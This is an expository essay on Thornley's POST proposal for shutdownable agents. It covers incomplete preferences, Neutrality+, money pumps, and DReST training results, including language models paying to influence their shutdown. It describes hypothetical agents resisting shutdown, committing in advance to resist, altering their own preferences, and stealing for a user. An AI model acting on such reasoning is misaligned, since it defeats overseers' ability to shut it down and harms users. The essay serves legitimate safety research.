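Thornley's Second Theorem applies only to agents with complete preferences. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, therefore proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences of a particular kind. He calls the condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
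- The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

The length of a trajectory is the number of steps before the agent shuts down.

On Thornley's behavioural definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. His example is someone who chooses at random between pistachio ice cream and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chips over plain mint. If this person were indifferent between pistachio and plain mint, they would always choose mint with chips over pistachio. They instead have a preferential gap, a lack of preference that can remain when one option is slightly improved.

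A POST agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, however much either one is improved. Suppose the agent cares only about making paperclips. It prefers two paperclips to one if both trajectories are equally long, but it would choose at random between making one paperclip in one step and making a million in two steps.

Thornley would rather have agents that do what we want, or that reliably dislike resisting shutdown. He offers POST as a backup in case training fails to produce either. He thinks POST is easier to train because it doesn't depend on complicated human preferences.

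### Why the agent doesn't resist at random

An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would be dangerous. Thornley argues that a competent agent won't do this, because it is never certain how long it will run. It might have a 99% chance of continuing for another step if it resists and a 1% chance if it doesn't, so both lengths are possible either way. Thornley calls two lotteries "same-length" when they give positive probability to exactly the same lengths, and POST allows the agent to have preferences between them.

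He rules out certainty because an agent that gave some length a probability of zero could never learn otherwise. It would also accept a bet in which it lost everything if it ran for that long and won nothing if it didn't.

The 1% could be much smaller, but it can't be zero. If the agent were certain that it would shut down unless it resisted, the two lotteries would no longer be same-length. The agent would then have no preference between them and would sometimes resist.

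Thornley wants the agent to have preferences only between same-length lotteries. When two lotteries have no lengths in common, he needs to assume only that an agent doesn't prefer one lottery to another unless it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second.

Lotteries that share some lengths but not all are harder. We might expect the agent to prefer a lottery that gives it a better trajectory in two of three equally likely states, if it has no preference between the trajectories in the third. Thornley shows where this leads with an agent that wants to earn money for its user:

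| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

Each lottery is better than the one below it in two states, and the trajectories in the remaining state have different lengths. But F is better than A in the same way, so the agent's preferences would form a cycle. With more states, Thornley can build such a cycle even if the agent prefers a lottery only when it is better in 99% of cases. He assumes that an agent with any preferences between partly overlapping lotteries would have them in clear cases like these, so the agent can avoid the cycle only by having no such preferences.

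### Refusing to pay for a longer run

Thornley expects that competent agents won't give anything up to shift probability between lotteries when they have no preference between them. For example, suppose an ice cream shop spins a wheel to decide which flavour you get for free, and you have no preference between the flavours. If the server offered to bias the wheel towards one of them for a dollar, you would presumably decline.

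A POST agent has no preference between lotteries of different lengths, so it won't give anything up to make one length more likely than another. Thornley calls this condition Neutrality. Given two same-length lotteries X and Y, the agent chooses X if it is at least as good as Y conditional on every possible length and better conditional on at least one.

In his main example, the paperclip agent can allow humans to shut it down or use some of its resources to resist, which costs it one paperclip:

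| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if it runs for one step | 1 (probability 0.9) | 0 (probability 0.1) |
| Paperclips if it runs for two steps | 3 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) |
| Expected total | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist, but a neutral agent chooses Allow because it makes one more paperclip that way for any given length of run.

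Thornley argues that this reasoning isn't a mistake by the neutral agent's own standards, though it can look like a well-known one. In an example he borrows from the philosopher James Joyce, a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether your windscreen ends up intact or smashed, you will wish you had kept the $10. You should still pay, because paying makes him much less likely to smash it. Thornley replies that the two cases differ because you prefer paying and having an intact windscreen to not paying and having a smashed one. The neutral agent has no such preference between two paperclips in two steps and one paperclip in one step.

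Neutrality keeps an agent from resisting shutdown only when resisting requires the agent to give up something it values. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, since the agent could have used the same time and energy to make paperclips. One exception is when the best place to build a factory happens to be on top of the shutdown button. For such cases, he suggests installing several buttons.

A stranger exception arises when the agent treats its own survival as evidence. Suppose it thinks that still running at the second step after resisting would show it was powerful enough to make ten paperclips. Resisting then gives it 0 paperclips if it runs for one step and 10 if it runs for two, while allowing shutdown gives it 1 and 3. Neither option is better at both lengths, so Neutrality doesn't rule out resisting.

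Thornley answers that surviving after hardly trying would be even better evidence of power. In his example, a feeble attempt gives the agent 11 paperclips if it survives, so the agent prefers a feeble attempt to a serious one. But the feeble attempt raises the agent's chance of reaching the second step only from 10% to 10.01%.

### Scoring each length separately

Neutrality doesn't determine the agent's choice when one option is better at one run length and worse at another. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or invest and earn $3 at the next step if it is still running. Investing is worse if the agent shuts down before then and better if it doesn't.

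Thornley's fuller condition, Neutrality+, settles such cases. The agent chooses the same-length lottery with the higher score

S(X) = u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + …

where X₁ is what the lottery gives conditional on a length of one, u₁ is the agent's utility function for lotteries of that length, and so on for every length that X makes possible. If a dollar counts equally at both lengths, taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

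To compare utilities across lengths, Thornley adapts a method from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Designers train the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries:

- Early: an even chance of earning $1 in one step or nothing in two.
- Late: an even chance of earning nothing in one step or $1 in two.

The agent is indifferent, so a dollar has the same value to it at either run length. Designers could use other lotteries to make a dollar count for more at one length than at the other.

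Expected utility theory would multiply each term in the score by the probability of that length, but Neutrality+ leaves these probabilities out. Even if the agent has accurate beliefs about them, it behaves like an expected utility maximiser who is certain that she can't change how long she will live.

The weights also don't change when the agent gets news about its future. If its user warns that there is a 99% chance of a shutdown before the investment pays off, the scores are still 2 and 3, so the agent still invests. Thornley criticises proposals that compensate an agent for shutting down because the agent would make such investments even when a shutdown was very likely to come first, and a neutral agent with these weights does the same.

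### Where independence fails

Thornley assumes that the agent satisfies all four axioms of expected utility theory among lotteries of any single length. Across lengths, the agent violates independence. Thornley acknowledges this in a note, with an example that assumes only Neutrality. The paperclip agent also violates independence under Neutrality+, although the coin toss below is not Thornley's example.

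If a fair coin lands tails, the agent will make no paperclips and will run for one step or two with equal probability. If it lands heads, the agent will choose between Allow and Resist. A paperclip counts equally at both lengths:

| When the agent evaluates | Average if it runs for one step | Average if it runs for two steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss, Allow | 0.45/0.70 ≈ 0.64 | 0.15/0.30 = 0.50 | 1.14 |
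| Before the toss, Resist | 0 | 0.90/0.70 ≈ 1.29 | 1.29 |
| After heads, Allow | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| After heads, Resist | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Before the toss, the agent plans to resist shutdown. After heads, it wants to allow the shutdown, so it violates dynamic consistency. It also violates independence, because the choice before the toss differs from the choice after heads only by including a 1/2 chance of tails, which was the same for both options.

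If the agent plans to allow shutdown, it will rarely reach the second step after heads. Most of its two-step trajectories will come from tails, where it makes nothing, and this lowers their average. Planning to resist adds many two-step trajectories in which it makes paperclips. The woman who considered only the outcomes in which she survived had the same problem.

Thornley's proof of Neutrality+ still uses a limited form of independence. When two lotteries have the same probability distribution over lengths, the agent is indifferent between them exactly when it is indifferent between their mixtures with any third lottery.

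As he states it, this condition conflicts with Neutrality+. The agent is indifferent between Early and Late, so the condition requires it to remain indifferent when each is mixed half and half with a one-step trajectory that earns nothing. But the Early mixture yields the dollar in only a third of the one-step cases, so its score is 1/3, while the Late mixture yields the dollar in every two-step case, so its score is 1. The agent therefore prefers the Late mixture.

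The proof still works if the condition covers only mixtures with lotteries that share no lengths with the two being compared. These are the only mixtures the proof uses, and they leave the averages at the original lengths unchanged.

### Money pumps and plans

Incomplete preferences can also leave an agent open to exploitation. Suppose the agent is due to make two paperclips in one step. Someone offers to swap this for five paperclips in two steps, and then to swap that for one paperclip in one step. The agent has no preference between the options in either trade, so it may accept both and end up with one paperclip instead of two.

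Gustafsson uses money pumps of this kind to argue that incomplete preferences are irrational. The danger for designers is that the agent might notice the problem and complete its preferences to protect itself, and the Second Theorem would then apply to it again.

Thornley's answer is resolute choice. Some philosophers think it irrational, but he replies that designers only need to know whether an agent can choose this way, and that it clearly can. He also cites others who dispute the money-pump argument, including Sami Petersen (*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, 2023).

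If a resolute agent keeps to its plans in general, and its plan was to resist shutdown, it will resist after the coin lands heads even though it would now prefer to allow shutdown.

Thornley discusses a similar problem, which he calls "managing the news". In his example, an agent can build a robot before a coin toss, and the robot will protect the agent from shutdown if the toss brings good news. He argues that this is unlikely to matter much, because the agent has to commit itself in advance and commitment uses resources. The agent builds the robot if it is free but not if it costs $1. On his numbers, if a dollar is worth the same to the agent however long it runs, the agent would pay up to about 42 cents.

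In the paperclip example, the agent would give up at most 1/14 of a paperclip to commit itself to resisting. But a resolute agent can commit itself just by making a plan, without building or buying anything, so the need to spend resources, which deters other agents, may not deter this one. The problem could come up often, because by the time humans want to shut an agent down, it will usually have learned many things since it started.

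A more limited kind of resolve would stop the trades. The agent could refuse any option it ranks below one it has already turned down. After giving up two paperclips in one step, it would refuse one paperclip in one step and keep the five. This rule doesn't commit the agent to resisting after heads, because it hasn't turned down anything better than Allow.

The limited rule still leaves the agent open to money pumps for independence, though. A seller could charge the agent a small fee before the toss for a device that makes it resist after heads. A fully resolute agent would get the same result for free. This may be the more serious problem in practice. If real agents always choose between same-length lotteries, as Thornley argues, then under Neutrality+ their preferences among their actual options are complete, so they would never face the trades that exploit incomplete preferences. They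 could still face a coin toss like this one.

Thornley recognises that money pumps for independence might lead an agent to change its preferences. He expects such changes to be difficult and to take a lot of resources. He also expects the agent to choose the method that takes the fewest resources, and that method would probably be easy for humans to notice.

He adds that an agent that can easily commit itself would probably commit to shutting down at once unless it gets the best possible news, which is fairly harmless. In the coin-toss example, suppose the agent can arrange that it will almost certainly shut down after one step if the coin lands tails. Its rare two-step trajectories then almost all follow heads. Planning to allow shutdown after heads now scores about 3.5 and planning to resist scores about 2, so the agent no longer prefers to resist. This helps only if the agent can arrange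 its own shutdown after bad news.

### Training agents to vary their length

To produce a POST agent, trainers must reward it for choosing randomly between trajectory lengths without teaching it to neglect its task. Thornley, Roman and colleagues tested a method called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST) in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024).

In experiments, simple agents collected coins in gridworlds, which are small mazes of square cells. The agents could delay shutdown by entering a cell that pressed a button. In one gridworld, an agent had four steps by default and eight if it pressed the button. It could collect a coin worth 2 in the shorter time or one worth 3 in the longer time.

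Each agent went through the same gridworld repeatedly, without being able to tell how often it had done so. The reward for a coin of value c on attempt i was

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where N is how often the agent has already chosen its current length, k is the number of available lengths, m is the most it could collect at that length, and λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the short length on its first two attempts. On the third, collecting everything available earns 0.9 if it chooses the short length again and about 1.11 if it chooses the long one. Since it can't remember its earlier choices, it can't simply alternate, so it does best by choosing at random.

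Thornley and colleagues measure two things:

- Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose.
- Neutrality measures how random its choice of length is. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

A policy that maximises the expected DReST reward over more than one attempt provably gets the highest possible scores for usefulness and neutrality. In the experiment, agents trained with this reward learned to be useful and neutral, and they didn't need many more attempts to learn to collect coins well than agents trained with an ordinary reward. But they learned a separate policy for each gridworld, so the experiment didn't test how they would behave in an unfamiliar one.

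Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested this next. They trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds, used another 96 to choose the training settings, and tested the agents on 200 that they hadn't seen. They used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. They also trained a language model on written versions of the task, in which it chose one of five courses of action:

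| Agent trained with DReST | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Neural network, A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

An agent choosing between two lengths has a neutrality of 0.75 if it picks one of them about 79% of the time, so the neural networks still often favoured one length. The PPO networks were 11% more useful than networks trained with an ordinary reward, and the A2C networks were 18% more useful. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random made the networks less likely to overfit to the training gridworlds.

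These tests measure POST, because each choice has a certain result. They don't show whether an agent would refuse to pay for a different chance of shutdown. In a later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen and colleagues tested this on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in a setting unlike their training. The models could now pay a cost to influence when they would shut down. Cullen and colleagues report these effects of DReST training:

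| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | From 0.62 to 0.30 | From 0.42 to 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | From 0.59 to 0.01 | From 0.53 to 0.00 |

This is encouraging, because the training carried over to a kind of choice the models weren't trained on. But a neutral agent would never pay, and Thornley's argument depends on agents reliably refusing to, while Qwen still paid with an average probability of 0.30.

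### What neutrality costs

Thorstad argues that the method sacrifices too much performance. He compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that they shouldn't pay their taxes, because they will be richer for not paying whether or not they go to jail. In his example, an agent has two steps, or five if it presses a button, which lets it collect more coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a neutral one presses it only half the time, even if the extra coins are extremely valuable.

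The usefulness score doesn't show this loss, because it compares the agent only with others that ran for the same length of time. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 if it runs for the short time or one worth 1,000 if it runs for the long time. A perfectly neutral agent collects an average of 501 and still gets a usefulness of 1. The finding that DReST agents were 11% and 18% more useful therefore doesn't answer Thorstad's objection. Thorstad acknowledges that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They chose it because an agent that collected as many coins as possible would have to prefer longer trajectories.

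Outside the gridworlds, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ wouldn't choose its length at random, because it would be choosing between same-length lotteries. But it would still lose value by ignoring how its actions affect its chance of shutdown. In an example from Thornley, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. If it is still running at the next step, it will earn another $100:

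| | Work | Steal |
|---|---|---|
| Total if it shuts down early | $1 | $2 |
| Total if it continues | $101 | $102 |
| Chance that it continues | 99% | 1% |
| Expected total | $100 | $3 |

The agent steals because stealing earns a dollar more at either run length. Stealing costs its user $97 in expected earnings and makes the agent's shutdown almost certain.

The agent is neutral about when humans shut it down, but not about ending in other ways. Thornley counts only the arrival of a shutdown signal as a shutdown, so a robot destroyed by a car may still have the same trajectory length as one that crosses the road safely. In his example, the signal will come at the fifth step whatever the robot does. If the robot crosses at once, it has an even chance of four useful steps or none, for an average of two. If it waits for a gap in the traffic, it gets three useful steps for certain, so it waits.

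Thornley accepts that recklessness is a drawback, but argues that humans can correct it because the agent will let them shut it down. After catching it stealing, they could retrain it to dislike breaking the law. If stealing then counted as $0 instead of $2, the agent would choose to work. But they might have to do this for many kinds of bad behaviour, and retraining wouldn't undo harm the agent had already caused.
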